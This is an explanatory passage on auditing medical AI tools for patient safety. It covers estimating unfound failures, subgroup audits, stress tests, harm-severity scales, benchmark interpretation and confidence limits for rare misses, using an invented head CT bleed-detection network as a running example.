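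### Estimating what both lists missed

The overlap between two lists gives a rough estimate of how many failures are on neither. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose that N failures exist in total, and that one team's chance of finding a failure doesn't depend on whether the other team found it. Shebl's second team found 17 of the first team's 50 failures, or 34%. If it also found 34% of all the failures that exist, then its own 50 failures are 34% of N:

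N = (50 × 50) / 17 ≈ 147

Together, the teams found 83 different failures (50 + 50 − 17), which leaves about 64 that neither found. By this estimate, two teams of experienced staff found a little over half of what could go wrong, and each team alone found about a third.

The estimate is sensitive to how one counts matches. The teams worked at different levels of detail, so Shebl sometimes had to match one failure on one list with two or three on the other. With 19 matches the total would be 132, and with 15 it would be 167.

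Shared blind spots cause a larger problem. Suppose the invented head CT service can fail in 100 ways. Hospital staff could foresee 60 of them, but the other 40 arise inside the model, where nobody on the staff would think to look. Two hospital teams each list 30 of the foreseeable failures, and 15 are on both lists. The formula gives 30 × 30 / 15 = 60, which is the correct number of foreseeable failures. It misses the other 40 because it can only count failures that both teams had some chance of finding.

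A weaker version of the same bias is almost unavoidable. Both teams list the obvious failures and tend to miss the obscure ones, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. Shebl's teams both missed at least one failure, omitted doses.

Differences in expertise push the estimate the other way. If a laboratory manager lists laboratory failures and pharmacists list pharmacy failures, the lists will overlap less than chance would predict, and the estimate will be too high. For AI tools, shared blind spots probably matter more, because most hospital staff know equally little about how the model works. A large overlap may therefore only mean that the two teams think alike, though a small one is still good evidence that a list is unfinished. A hospital that wants to find failures should choose a second team as different as possible from the first, perhaps with an engineer from the manufacturer,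 even though this makes the estimate less reliable.

### The medical algorithmic audit

More meetings won't uncover a failure that nobody could foresee. To find it, somebody has to run the system on real or altered cases and study its errors. Liu and colleagues set out a procedure for this search, which they call a medical algorithmic audit. They adapted it from a more general framework for auditing AI by Raji and colleagues. It has five stages:

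| Stage | What the auditors do | In the invented network |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | State the intended use, the expected benefit and any outcome that must never occur | A doctor must never send a patient home because no flag appeared |
| Mapping | Do an FMEA of the software and the clinical pathway; find the people and data the audit needs | The table of eight failures |
| Collecting material | Gather test data, records from actual use, earlier evaluations and a description of the training data | A year of scans, with the tool's outputs and the radiologists' reports |
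| Testing | Review errors, compare subgroups and alter inputs | Every missed bleed, sorted by type of bleed and scanner |
| Reflection | Weigh the errors against the intended use, decide what to change and plan the next audit | The tool stops reading scans from one scanner until the maker fixes it |

The audit starts from a list of risks compiled by experts, but Liu and colleagues expect the FMEA to guide the auditors' thinking, not to assure them that they have anticipated every risk.

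Hospitals can do most of this without the manufacturer's proprietary data or code. Liu and colleagues give access to the training data low priority, because a neural network can make almost no errors on the data it learned from and still do badly on other data. A written description of the training data is more useful, since it may show which kinds of patients were scarce. Auditors also rarely need the model's code. They can get most of the benefit by submitting new cases and seeing the outputs, which Liu and colleagues want developers to make possible.

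Establishing the right answers is harder. In routine use, nobody confirms the diagnosis for every scan, so the auditors may have to treat the radiologist's report as correct. A bleed that both the tool and the radiologist missed would then count as a correct result, although this is the error the invented network most needs to find. Follow-up scans, readmissions and deaths can reveal some of these missed bleeds.

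Testing usually begins with exploratory error analysis. Auditors look at each false alarm and each miss, alongside cases the system got right, and ask what the errors have in common. They also look for single errors that would surprise a clinician, such as a missed bleed that any trainee would see. Liu and colleagues count a correct answer as an error if the system clearly reached it in a flawed way. For example, a model might diagnose skin cancer from the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious moles. It would be right about many marked moles but unreliable on unmarked ones.

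Next, the auditors compare results across subgroups. Some are based on details that hospitals already record, such as age, sex and the site where staff took the scan. Others are based on experts' knowledge of the task, such as thin bleeds at the edge of the brain. Hospital databases are unlikely to have a field for these, so somebody usually has to go back and label the cases. Labelling costs money, so Liu and colleagues suggest using the FMEA's ranking to decide which labels to pay for. The error analysis may then reveal subgroups that nobody had planned to test.

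The choice of measure affects which subgroup looks worst. Researchers often report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A model that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. Liu and colleagues reprint results for a model that looks for diabetic eye disease in ten groups of patients. The lowest AUC was 0.889, in a study of Malay patients in Singapore, but the model's sensitivity, the share of disease it detected, was still 97.1% in that group. Its sensitivity was lowest, at 91.8%, in a Mexican group with an AUC of 0.950, so an auditor looking for missed disease would have started with the wrong group by using AUC alone.

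A bad result in a small subgroup may also be due to chance, especially if the auditors have checked dozens of subgroups. Liu and colleagues therefore treat such a result as a lead to follow up in a larger sample, which can be hard to assemble for a rare condition.

### Averages that hide a subgroup

Good average accuracy can hide serious failure in a subgroup that nobody has labelled. Researchers call this hidden stratification. Suppose that 100 of the invented network's 5,000 bleeds each year are epidural and that the tool misses every one. If it misses 150 of the other 4,900, its sensitivity is:

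(0 + 4,750) / 5,000 = 95%

The headline figure is still 95%, with the same 250 misses, although the tool is useless for a type of bleed that can kill within hours. Even if the network compared this tool with one that detected epidural bleeds as reliably as other types, the overall difference would be only about two percentage points, because epidural bleeds make up 2% of the total. A hospital could easily attribute that difference to chance or to a slightly harder set of scans.

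Liu and colleagues describe a real model built to detect pneumothorax on chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 in patients with a chest drain and 0.77 in patients without one. A chest drain is a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition, so patients with one have already been diagnosed. The model had learned to recognise the treatment, and it performed worse on untreated patients, including those a detection tool is supposed to help, whose pneumothorax nobody has noticed yet.

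Testing the model on more X-rays from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because those X-rays would have shown chest drains too. Somebody had to suspect the drains and label the images that contained them. Software that groups similar images can suggest subgroups without labels, but a clinician still has to work out what each group has in common and whether it matters.

### The hip fracture audit

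*Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (Oakden-Rayner, 2021) includes a full audit of a model that detects hip fractures on X-rays. The model dates from 2017, so the audit is a better guide to how to search for failures than to how current models fail. The model was trained on 45,786 hip images from the Royal Adelaide Hospital. The main test used 400 other images from the same hospital, half of them with fractures.

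The model did very well by the usual measures. Its AUC was 0.994, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists who read the same images on diagnostic monitors. It correctly identified 99.5% of the healthy hips as healthy and detected 95.5% of the fractures. The best radiologist detected 94.5% of the fractures, according to the University of Adelaide's *Algorithmic audit for safer medical AI systems*.

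The planned subgroup tests showed little cause for concern. The model performed slightly worse on patients over 80, but the radiologists also did worse on them. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, had also defined types of fracture in advance by where the bone had broken and how far the pieces had moved. The model did worse than the radiologists on nine subtle fractures (AUC 0.964 against 0.982) but matched or beat them on all the other types.

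She then looked at the errors. At these rates, the model made ten, missing nine fractures and raising one false alarm. Patients with abnormal bones or joints seemed to appear too often among the errors, so she went back through all 400 images and labelled the ones that showed Paget's disease, which distorts bone, or a badly deformed hip joint. There were only six, and the model had got three wrong. Its error rate was 50% in this subgroup and 2.5% overall.

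The same radiologist had not included abnormal bones when she chose the planned subgroups, but she recognised the pattern once she saw the errors. In the university's account, she says the risks "were only detected via audit". The 50% figure is very uncertain because it comes from six images, and the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 88%. But even 12% is several times the overall rate, which is a good reason to collect more X-rays of patients with Paget's disease before relying on the model for them. The audit would have missed the problem if the random sample of 400 had contained no such patients.

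One error did not fit any subgroup. The model missed a fracture whose pieces had clearly moved apart, which a radiologist would be unlikely to overlook. Oakden-Rayner looked for an explanation in heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a model's output. The maps often highlighted a smooth curve along the inside of the hip, which doctors also check for breaks, but rarely the outer edge of the bone, even where it was plainly broken. In the missed case, the broken pieces had lined up so that the curve looked intact. She suggests that this may have misled the model but calls the idea speculative because it rests on one image.

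Heat maps are weak evidence in any case. Another paper in the thesis, written with Marzyeh Ghassemi and Andrew Beam, cites experiments in which untrained networks produced reassuring maps, and others in which small changes to an image made the model's answer wrong but hardly altered the map. It recommends that auditors use heat maps to look for patterns across many cases, and that doctors not rely on them to check a single diagnosis.

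The most dangerous result came from a test at a second hospital. On 81 X-rays from Stanford, 40 of them with fractures, the model's sensitivity fell from 95.5% to 75%, so it missed one fracture in four. Its AUC was still 0.98 because AUC depends only on how the model ranks the cases. Many of the Stanford fractures scored higher than the healthy hips but below the fixed threshold of 0.62, so the model missed them. A threshold of 0.0001 would have raised sensitivity to 97.4%, with specificity at 87.8%.

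Oakden-Rayner and her co-authors could not explain the shift. They describe the original threshold as clinically unusable at Stanford, and a hospital that had read only the AUC would have had no warning. A hospital can correct for this fairly easily by testing the tool on its own stored X-rays and setting the threshold before any patient depends on it. But 40 fractures are too few to set a threshold precisely, and the hospital would have to repeat the test if it changed its equipment.

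The audit also excluded images that showed metal hip implants, because the model was not designed for hips with them. The team had no data on race or ethnicity for the Adelaide patients, so it could not test for differences between those groups.

### Changing the input on purpose

Stored cases contain only the combinations of patient, disease and scanner that happened to occur. In a stress test, auditors alter a case and check whether the output changes when it shouldn't, or stays the same when it should change. Liu and colleagues call this adversarial testing, a term borrowed from computer security, although in medicine the aim is usually to imitate problems that arise by chance rather than deliberate attacks. They cite work by DeGrave and colleagues on a model that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Such tests showed that the position of the patient's shoulders could mislead the model,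 as could the markers that radiographers place on an image to show left and right.

For the invented head CT tool, the auditors could start with 200 scans on which it correctly flagged a bleed. They might then produce several versions of each:

- the same scan with the head tilted a few degrees
- the same scan with blurring like that caused by a restless patient
- the same scan in thicker slices
- the same scan processed to show bone, as in the image transfer failure on the team's list

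The patient has a bleed in every version, so the auditors know the right answer without asking a radiologist to read the scans again. If tilting the head makes 30 of the 200 flags disappear, they have found both a failure mode and its cause, which is difficult with ordinary cases because those differ in many ways. The tool can't be expected to find blood on the bone version, so those images test whether it rejects them, as it should, or treats them as a normal scan.

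Auditors can also use stress tests to check an explanation suggested by earlier errors. In the hip fracture audit, they could digitally move the broken pieces in other X-rays until the inner edges formed a smooth curve. If the model then missed fractures it had previously detected, this would support Oakden-Rayner's explanation much better than one image can.

The auditors can test a language model by altering the wording of its input. If the invented network's model drafts reports from dictated findings, they could move the mention of the bleed from the first sentence to the last, abbreviate "subdural haematoma" to "SDH", or add a long paragraph about the sinuses. The draft should report the bleed every time. Because the output can vary between runs of the same input, they would have to run each version several times, including the original, before concluding that the wording caused an omission.

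Error analysis can suggest which words to change. In the radiology summaries for patients, for example, failures clustered around the word "suspicious". An auditor could replace it with a plainer phrase in the same reports and see whether the failures stopped. If they did, the word itself would be the likely cause; otherwise, it would be more likely that reports containing the word describe harder cases.

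An altered scan may not resemble anything a real scanner would produce, so a failure on it may never occur in practice. The auditors should look for real cases with the same feature before they restrict the tool. Passing is even less conclusive, because the tests cover only the alterations somebody thought of, just as an FMEA covers only the failures somebody thought to list. The invented network could rely less on imagination by taking its alterations from its own records. If its scanners used 40 combinations of slice thickness and image processing last year, the auditors can test all 40, including those no one on the team remembers using.

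## Estimating how badly a patient would be harmed

After the team finds a failure, it scores how severely that failure could harm a patient. The size of the software's mistake is a poor guide to this. A single missing flag can lead to a death, while a draft report that gives a patient's age as 17 instead of 71 is glaringly wrong but will probably hurt nobody.

### An official scale

Teams usually pick the severity from an ordered list of levels. The NHS scale for digital systems has five. The table gives the whole scale, rearranged by type of harm:

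| Harm | One patient | Several patients |
|---|---|---|
| Death | Major | Catastrophic |
| Permanent life-changing incapacity, or a condition likely to end in that or in death | Major | Catastrophic |
| Severe injury or incapacity, no recovery expected in the short term | Major | Catastrophic |
| Severe injury or incapacity, recovery expected in the short term | Considerable | Major |
| Severe psychological trauma | Considerable | Major |
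| Minor injury, no recovery expected in the short term | Significant | Considerable |
| Significant psychological trauma | Significant | Considerable |
| Minor injury, recovery expected in the short term | Minor | Significant |
| Minor psychological upset or inconvenience | Minor | Significant |
| Any negligible consequence | Minor | Not listed |

Harm to several patients scores one level higher than the same harm to one patient, however many patients there are. Two deaths and two hundred deaths both count as "catastrophic", so a team that worries about a faulty update at many hospitals needs to record the number of patients separately. The scale also puts a condition that is likely to be fatal on the same level as death. An unreported, growing bleed can therefore count as "major" while the patient still feels well.

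The same words can mean different things on other NHS scales. RDaSH's *Appendix 10 Risk Matrix* (2023), from an NHS trust in the north of England, classes an incident leading to death as "catastrophic", the top score of 5. The invented man of seventy who died after a missed bleed would score 5 on that scale but 4, "major", on the national one. Scores from two hospitals are therefore directly comparable only if both used the same scale. The national rules may change, since NHS England's consultation on improving its two clinical risk standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to its *Clinical Risk Management* (2018).

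### The worst credible outcome or the expected one

The same failure can end in several ways, and the NHS table gives no rule for choosing which ending to score. In the invented head CT network, the tool and the radiologist both miss the bleeds of ten patients a year, one of whom dies or is permanently disabled. Suppose the other nine fare as follows:

| Outcome (invented) | Patients a year | P2 | NHS level |
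|---|---|---|---|
| Death or permanent disability | 1 | 0.1 | Major |
| Severe injury, recovery within weeks | 3 | 0.3 | Considerable |
| Headaches that clear up within days | 6 | 0.6 | Minor |

A team that scores the worst credible outcome writes "major", and a team that scores the most likely outcome writes "minor". Another option is the expected outcome, an average weighted by probability. If the team numbers the levels from 1 for minor to 5 for catastrophic, the average is:

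(1 × 4 + 3 × 3 + 6 × 1) / 10 = 1.9

This rounds to 2, or "significant", a level that describes none of the ten patients. The calculation also counts one death as exactly as bad as four short-lived headaches. The scale ranks harms but doesn't measure how much worse one is than another, so averaging its levels makes little sense.

Averages can hide the worst case in published tests too. *IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm from omissions in language models' answers on a scale from 0 to 4. GPT-5.2 averaged about 1.8 on nine scenarios about harm reduction (limiting the damage from risky behaviour), but it scored the maximum of 4.0 on one of them.

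The worst credible outcome is the better starting point for an analysis of catastrophes. It has to be credible because, with enough bad luck, almost any error could kill someone. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), an audit of AI decisions on hospital cases, scores each decision by its most serious credible consequence. A rating of moderate or severe requires a credible path to significant harm for that particular patient, not just a theoretical worst case. By that rule, a lost alert would score low on a quiet afternoon and high during the long night queue, so the team should give it two rows.

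Even with that limit, many failures in an emergency department will be rated "major", and the scores will barely distinguish them. The team can avoid this by keeping all three outcomes, each with its own P2, but it must then match each severity to the right probability. If an analyst writes "major" but uses the probability of any harm, the invented network will appear to have ten deaths or permanent disabilities a year instead of one.

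### Estimating P2 from patients' outcomes

A real hospital would need evidence to estimate P2, the chance that a hazardous situation leads to harm. The best evidence comes from patients whose diagnosis was late or missed. In principle, researchers could find patients whose scans showed a bleed that nobody reported, follow them, and count how many died or became permanently disabled.

Finding those patients without bias is difficult. Suppose the invented network searches eight years of records for people who came back with a bleed that staff had missed on an earlier scan. It finds 40, of whom 8 died or were permanently disabled, so it estimates P2 at 20%. But the search misses patients who recovered at home, because they had no reason to come back. If radiologists reread the old scans and find another 40 missed bleeds, all in patients who recovered, the estimate falls to 8 in 80, or 10%.

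Rereading takes a lot of work, because a random sample of 10,000 scans from this network would contain, on average, only one bleed that both readers missed. The network could instead study the 200 bleeds a year that radiologists missed before it had the tool. But the bleeds that both readers miss are probably fainter, and their outcomes may differ.

Small studies can easily miss the worst outcomes. In the British audit of a bleed detector, the auditors judged none of the tool's 16 misses significant. Their judgement wasn't based on a follow-up of the patients, but even a follow-up of all 16 couldn't rule out a P2 of 10%. At that rate, the chance of seeing no death or permanent disability among 16 patients is 0.9^16, or about 19%.

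Some patients who die after a missed bleed would have died even with a prompt diagnosis. If 4% of similar patients die or become disabled despite a prompt diagnosis, and 10% do after a miss, the miss adds about six percentage points to the risk. The patients need to be matched on the size of the bleed, age and any use of blood thinners, or the comparison will mostly reflect who was sicker to begin with. P2 also depends on whether the delay is two hours or two days, so the network would need a separate estimate for the 240 patients a year whose bleeds the radiologist catches after the software misses them.

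### The diseases behind the likeliest diagnosis

When a tool names a diagnosis, the harm depends on what else the patient might have. Humpherys and Jones (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Risk*, give the example of a patient in an emergency department with chest discomfort. An AI tool reports reflux, which is stomach acid rising into the gullet, as the most likely cause. Internally, it gave reflux a probability of 52% and divided the rest among four other causes. The outcome of interest is death or cardiac arrest within 30 days. All the figures, including the risks, are hypothetical and chosen to illustrate the method:

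| Cause | Probability of the cause | Risk of death or cardiac arrest if the patient has it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflux or related disease | 0.52 | 0.001 | 0.00052 |
| Muscle or joint pain | 0.18 | 0.001 | 0.00018 |
| Acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart) | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.02700 |
| Pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung) | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.00800 |
| Aortic dissection (a tear in the body's main artery) | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.02000 |
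| **Total** | **1.00** | | **0.05570** |

A doctor who looks up the risk for reflux gets 0.001, or 1 in 1,000. Adding up the risk over every possible cause gives 0.0557, which is more than fifty times as high. Of 1,000 patients with this output, about 56 would die or have a cardiac arrest, and 55 of them would have one of the three serious causes. Aortic dissection accounts for 20 of those events, although its probability is only 4%. Reflux is the most likely cause, so an accuracy test would often count the label as correct.

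The conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact figures. If the risks for all three serious diseases were ten times lower, they would still total 0.0062, about six times the risk for reflux.

Humpherys and Jones use "hardening" to mean replacing a set of probabilities with the most likely label. Hardening discards the probabilities of the other causes and encourages people to apply the risk of patients who have reflux to patients who only probably have it. This is a problem even when the label has a high probability. Humpherys and Jones describe two patients with the same leading diagnosis at 70%, whose risks are 1.3% and 27.7% because the remaining 30% is assigned to a mild condition in one patient and a deadly one in the other. The invented head CT tool also hardens its output. If its threshold is 50%, a scan with a 40% probability of a bleed goes into the ordinary queue with a scan that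 has a 0.1% probability, and the radiologist sees no difference between them in the queue.

The sum is accurate only if the tool's probabilities are right and, once the disease is known, other facts about the patient don't change the risk. The second assumption is often doubtful, since a clot in the lung is probably more dangerous at 85 than at 30. A tool's probabilities can also become wrong when it moves to another hospital. In a second hypothetical example, a breast imaging tool gives a lesion a cancer risk of 2.5%. If serious categories make up 40% of cases at the new clinic instead of 10%, the corrected risk is 4.6%.

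The risks in the chest example also assume usual care. If the label "reflux" leads a doctor to send home a patient with a torn aorta, that patient no longer gets usual care, and the true risk is probably higher than 50%. So 0.0557 is the patient's risk under usual care, not the P2 of a missed diagnosis. To estimate that P2, the hospital would still need outcomes from patients whose disease was missed.

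### Severe harm in the NOHARM benchmark

Few hospitals have such outcomes for advice written by language models, so researchers instead ask experts what harm the advice could do. For *First, do NOHARM* (2025), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues built a large test of this kind from real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. They altered details to protect the patients and selected 100 cases from ten specialties. Each case also has ten variants, with changes that shouldn't affect the advice, for a total of 1,100 tasks.

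In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to a cancer drug but wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to prevent another reaction. Wu and colleagues present Gemini's answer as the weaker one.

To score such answers, the researchers listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take in the 100 cases, some sensible and some not. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9, giving 12,747 ratings in total. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 mean that omitting the action could cause mild, moderate and severe harm, respectively. Ratings of 3, 2 and 1 mean that taking it could cause mild, moderate and severe harm. Ratings from 4 to 6 mean the balance of benefit and harm is uncertain. A language model then matches each answer to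 the actions on the list.

The main results cover 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Omissions, such as leaving out an essential test, made up more than 80% of severe errors. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst system did better than no advice. The benchmark first appeared in 2025, and earlier versions give different figures because the team has since revised it and tested newer models.

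These percentages don't count injured patients, and Wu and colleagues warn against reading them as real-world event rates. The benchmark has no data on how often doctors would supply the missing action, or how often patients would come to severe harm without it. If, to use invented numbers, doctors supplied it in nine out of ten cases and one in ten of the remaining patients came to severe harm, the worst system's 24.6% would shrink to about 0.25%. The reduction would be much smaller with careless doctors and sicker patients.

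The scoring lowers the rates by counting an error as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe, and otherwise dropping it a level. The automatic grader raises them because it often counts an action as omitted when the answer implies it without stating it. The rates also include many omissions of counselling and follow-up, which some doctors wouldn't expect in a reply. The cases were mostly puzzling but not urgent, so the results are weak evidence about emergencies such as a brain bleed.

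For its overall score, the benchmark weights mild, moderate and severe harms 1, 8 and 24. If the invented network gave those weights to its ten patients, the one death or permanent disability would make up 44% of the total harm score, up from 21% when it numbered the NHS levels from 1 to 5. But Wu and colleagues chose their weights to keep the ranking of systems stable. They didn't measure how much worse a death is than a mild injury, so a hospital shouldn't use the weights as if they had.

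ARISE, the research network behind the benchmark, lets developers submit their own systems to its *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard*, so the ranking can change. Mullie (2026), in *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study*, claims a win for his company's clinical tool. But Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant differences among the four clinical tools, so a narrow lead over another clinical tool may be chance. They did find that the clinical tools as a group beat the general models. Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, which compared two clinical tools with three general models. The two studies used different tasks and models, and neither establishes which kind of system would harm fewer patients.

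### How far raters agree on severity

Expert ratings are less reliable than they seem. Wu and colleagues report that physicians' ratings were concordant for 95.5% of clearly appropriate or inappropriate actions, but they count any ratings within a three-point range as concordant. Three physicians who rate an omission 7, 8 and 9 are concordant, although one considers it mild, another moderate and the third severe. The figure shows that physicians agree on what a doctor should do, which is easier than agreeing on how much harm an error would cause.

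Chen and colleagues tested agreement on harm directly. They had ten annotators with clinical backgrounds rate the same 50 AI errors and measured how often they agreed that an error could cause moderate or severe harm. The result was a kappa of 0.16. Kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

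A kappa of 0 means that raters agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means that they always agree. If two raters each call half of all errors harmful, they will agree 50% of the time by chance. A kappa of 0.16 would then mean that they agree 58% of the time, which is only slightly better. The test was hard because it used only cases that somebody had already identified as errors and left out the plainly harmless decisions on which everyone would agree.

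The Geneva reviewers of AI-written discharge summaries agreed much more closely, but they had done a round of practice first and reviewed only four patients' records. Training probably helps, but a hospital's own clinicians may not agree as well on a wider range of patients.

A simpler scale may also help. Asgari and colleagues asked two clinicians to label each error in AI-written notes "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and "minor" otherwise. A senior clinician settled disagreements. The clinicians classed 44% of hallucinations as major but only 16.7% of omissions. Omissions were so much more common that they still produced 286 major errors, against 84 from hallucinations. The label is fairly easy to apply because clinicians only have to judge whether an error could change care. But it doesn't measure how severe the harm would be, so a changed painkiller and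 an untreated bleed both count as major.

Automatic raters don't remove the problem. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) proposes using a jury of language models in place of physicians' ratings, which are slow and expensive to collect. Chen and colleagues compared a single language model with physicians and found a kappa of 0.21 for agreement on whether a decision was potentially unsafe. The model rated 50% of decisions as potentially unsafe, while physicians rated 23.5% that way. Physicians gave a lower severity rating to 71% of the decisions the model rated severe. Several models might do better than one, but they could share the same bias.

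When raters disagree, the final score can depend heavily on the rule for combining their ratings. Suppose three clinicians rate a missed bleed as severe, severe and moderate. The unanimity rule in NOHARM gives moderate, while Chen and colleagues take the middle score, which is severe. If the ratings are severe, mild and mild, the middle score is mild, but Chen and colleagues send any case with a gap of two levels or more to a senior physician. A similar rule would suit the head CT team, because the clinician who rates an error as severe may know of a danger that the other two have missed, and an average would hide it.

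### Scoring the whole course of care

A patient can be harmed before receiving a correct diagnosis. In the invented network, all 240 patients whose bleeds only the radiologist caught end up with a correct report. A test that checked only the final diagnosis would record no failures among them, even if some waited hours for it.

Chen and colleagues tried to measure this kind of harm in AI advice. They replayed 300 cases step by step, including 96 admissions to the heart department of a Chinese hospital. At each step, an AI system received only the evidence available by then and had to decide on tests, treatment and whether to send the patient home. Raters knew the final diagnosis but were told to judge each decision on the evidence available when the system made it. The researchers used physicians' ratings of a sample to correct the rates from an automatic judge.

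Among runs on the Chinese cases that reached an acceptable final diagnosis, 55.2% included at least one decision that could cause moderate or severe harm. The plausible range is wide, from 42.9% to 66.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of its runs, but 35.2% of those successful runs included a potentially harmful decision. Systems also ranked differently on harm than on accuracy. Gemma-3-27B got the final diagnosis right more often than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but its correct runs were more likely to include a dangerous step.

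The most common failure was omitting an urgent action (42%), followed by settling on a diagnosis too early (15%). The share of potentially harmful decisions rose from 23% at admission to 29% at the last step before discharge, when an error can send a sick patient home.

The 55.2% depends partly on the number of decisions. If each of four decisions independently had a 25% chance of being unsafe, 68% of patients would have at least one unsafe decision. The rate was 76.2% in American admissions with more steps and 39.6% in short teaching cases, although the mix of AI systems also differed. A hospital comparing two tools should therefore use cases of the same length, or count unsafe decisions per step as well as per patient.

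The replay also can't show how the AI's decisions would have affected the patient. If the system ordered a test that the real doctors never ordered, no result came back, and if it withheld a drug, the recorded patient still got it. The ratings are still judgements of potential harm, and raters often disagree. But they do record the delay, the missing test and the early discharge. The head CT team could likewise score the wait for each of its 240 late bleeds as well as the final report.

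## Estimating how often a rare failure occurs

P1, the probability that a hazardous situation arises, is undefined until the team decides what counts as one occasion. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) gives the example of a 40% chance of rain, which is ambiguous unless the forecaster defines the event. The invented head CT tool misses 5% of bleeds, or 0.25% of scans. The tool and the radiologist both miss the same bleed in 0.01% of scans, so a team that confuses this figure with the 5% will be wrong by a factor of 500.

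The tool's miss rate for bleeds is the easiest of these to measure because it requires only stored scans. If the tool misses 25 of 500 test bleeds, its true miss rate is probably between 3% and 7%. Estimation is difficult when a failure is so rare that it never occurs in the test.

### What a test without failures proves

Suppose the true miss rate is p. The tool detects each bleed with probability 1 − p, so it detects all n bleeds in a test with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the miss rate at which a test with no misses would happen only 5% of the time:

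(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Any higher miss rate would make a result with no misses even less likely, so the team can rule out higher rates with 95% confidence. For large n, the limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Bleeds tested, none missed | Highest miss rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% (1 in 1,000) |

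Showing a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes 2,995 bleeds without a miss. If the tool misses one, the team has to add the probability of exactly one miss to the left side of the equation:

(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1) = 0.05

The test then needs about 4,740 bleeds. The team should choose the size of the test in advance, because adding cases until the result looks acceptable gives a bad tool several chances to pass.

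A good tool can easily fail such a test. A tool with a true miss rate of 1 in 2,000, half the limit, would have only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 bleeds without a miss. A failed test is therefore weak evidence that a tool is unsafe, and a manufacturer that wants to be fairly sure of passing needs a much better tool or a much larger test.

Published results sometimes ignore the uncertainty in a clean result. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Performance Analysis of a Scanner-Integrated Artificial Intelligence Model* reports a sensitivity of 100% for head scans taken under a trauma protocol and gives the 95% interval as 100% too. A common approximation, which fits the study's other intervals, puts the limits of the interval at:

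s ± 1.96 × √(s × (1 − s) / n)

Here s is the sensitivity. When s is 1, the term under the root is zero, so the formula gives an uncertainty of zero however small the test. But the study's other figures imply that the trauma group had about 35 bleeds, so the true miss rate there could be as high as 8%.

The zero-failure formula assumes that the bleeds in the test set are a random sample of those the tool will be used on, and that each is a separate case. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (Alexopoulos, Tan and colleagues, 2026) lists the test sets of 89 studies, some counted in patients and others in images. Burduja's 2020 study, for example, used 145,522 images from 3,528 patients, or about 41 images each. If a model made no errors on that set, the upper limit on its error rate would be about 1 in 49,000 if we counted images and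 about 1 in 1,200 if we counted patients. The patient-based limit is the better guide, because neighbouring slices of the same head look much alike. The limit for missed bleeds would be higher still, since only patients with a bleed count towards it.

### Ten bleeds in the posterior fossa

A bleed in the posterior fossa, the space at the back of the skull that holds the cerebellum and the brainstem, can press on the brainstem and stop a patient's breathing. Suppose 10 of the 500 bleeds in the invented tool's test set were in the posterior fossa and the tool detected all 10. The manufacturer could truthfully report 100% sensitivity for this subgroup, but the true miss rate could still be 26%.

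The invented network sees 5,000 bleeds a year. If 2% of them are in the posterior fossa, as in the test set, that is 100 a year. The tool would leave 5 of these unflagged at its average miss rate and 26 at the upper limit, and the test result is compatible with either number.

A result with no misses is even weaker evidence if the team singled out the subgroup because of that result. Suppose a tool misses 20% of bleeds in each of 20 subgroups, and the test set has ten bleeds from each. Each subgroup has a 0.8^10, or about 11%, chance of showing no misses, so about two of the 20 will show none by luck.

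To lower the upper limit on the miss rate for posterior fossa bleeds to 5%, the network needs to test the tool on 59 of them without a miss. These make up 2% of all bleeds, so the test set would need about 2,950 bleeds, or seven months of the network's scans. Showing that the tool misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 posterior fossa bleeds would take 30 years of scans.

### The size of real test sets

Most manufacturers test on far fewer cases. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices cleared between 1995 and 2023. Only 323 had a reported sample size. The median was 300 cases, and the middle half ranged from 135 to 700. Even if all 300 cases in a typical test had the disease and the device missed none, its miss rate could still be 1%. If only half had the disease, it could be 2%. The number of cleared devices has since reached 1,357,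 according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, and the newer devices may have had larger tests.

Tests of head imaging tools are about the same size. *Systematic analysis of the test design and performance of AI/ML-based medical devices* describes 16 American triage devices that look for bleeding, blocked large arteries or both. Their manufacturers tested them on an average of 415 images (range 198 to 1,320) and reported an average sensitivity of 93.6%.

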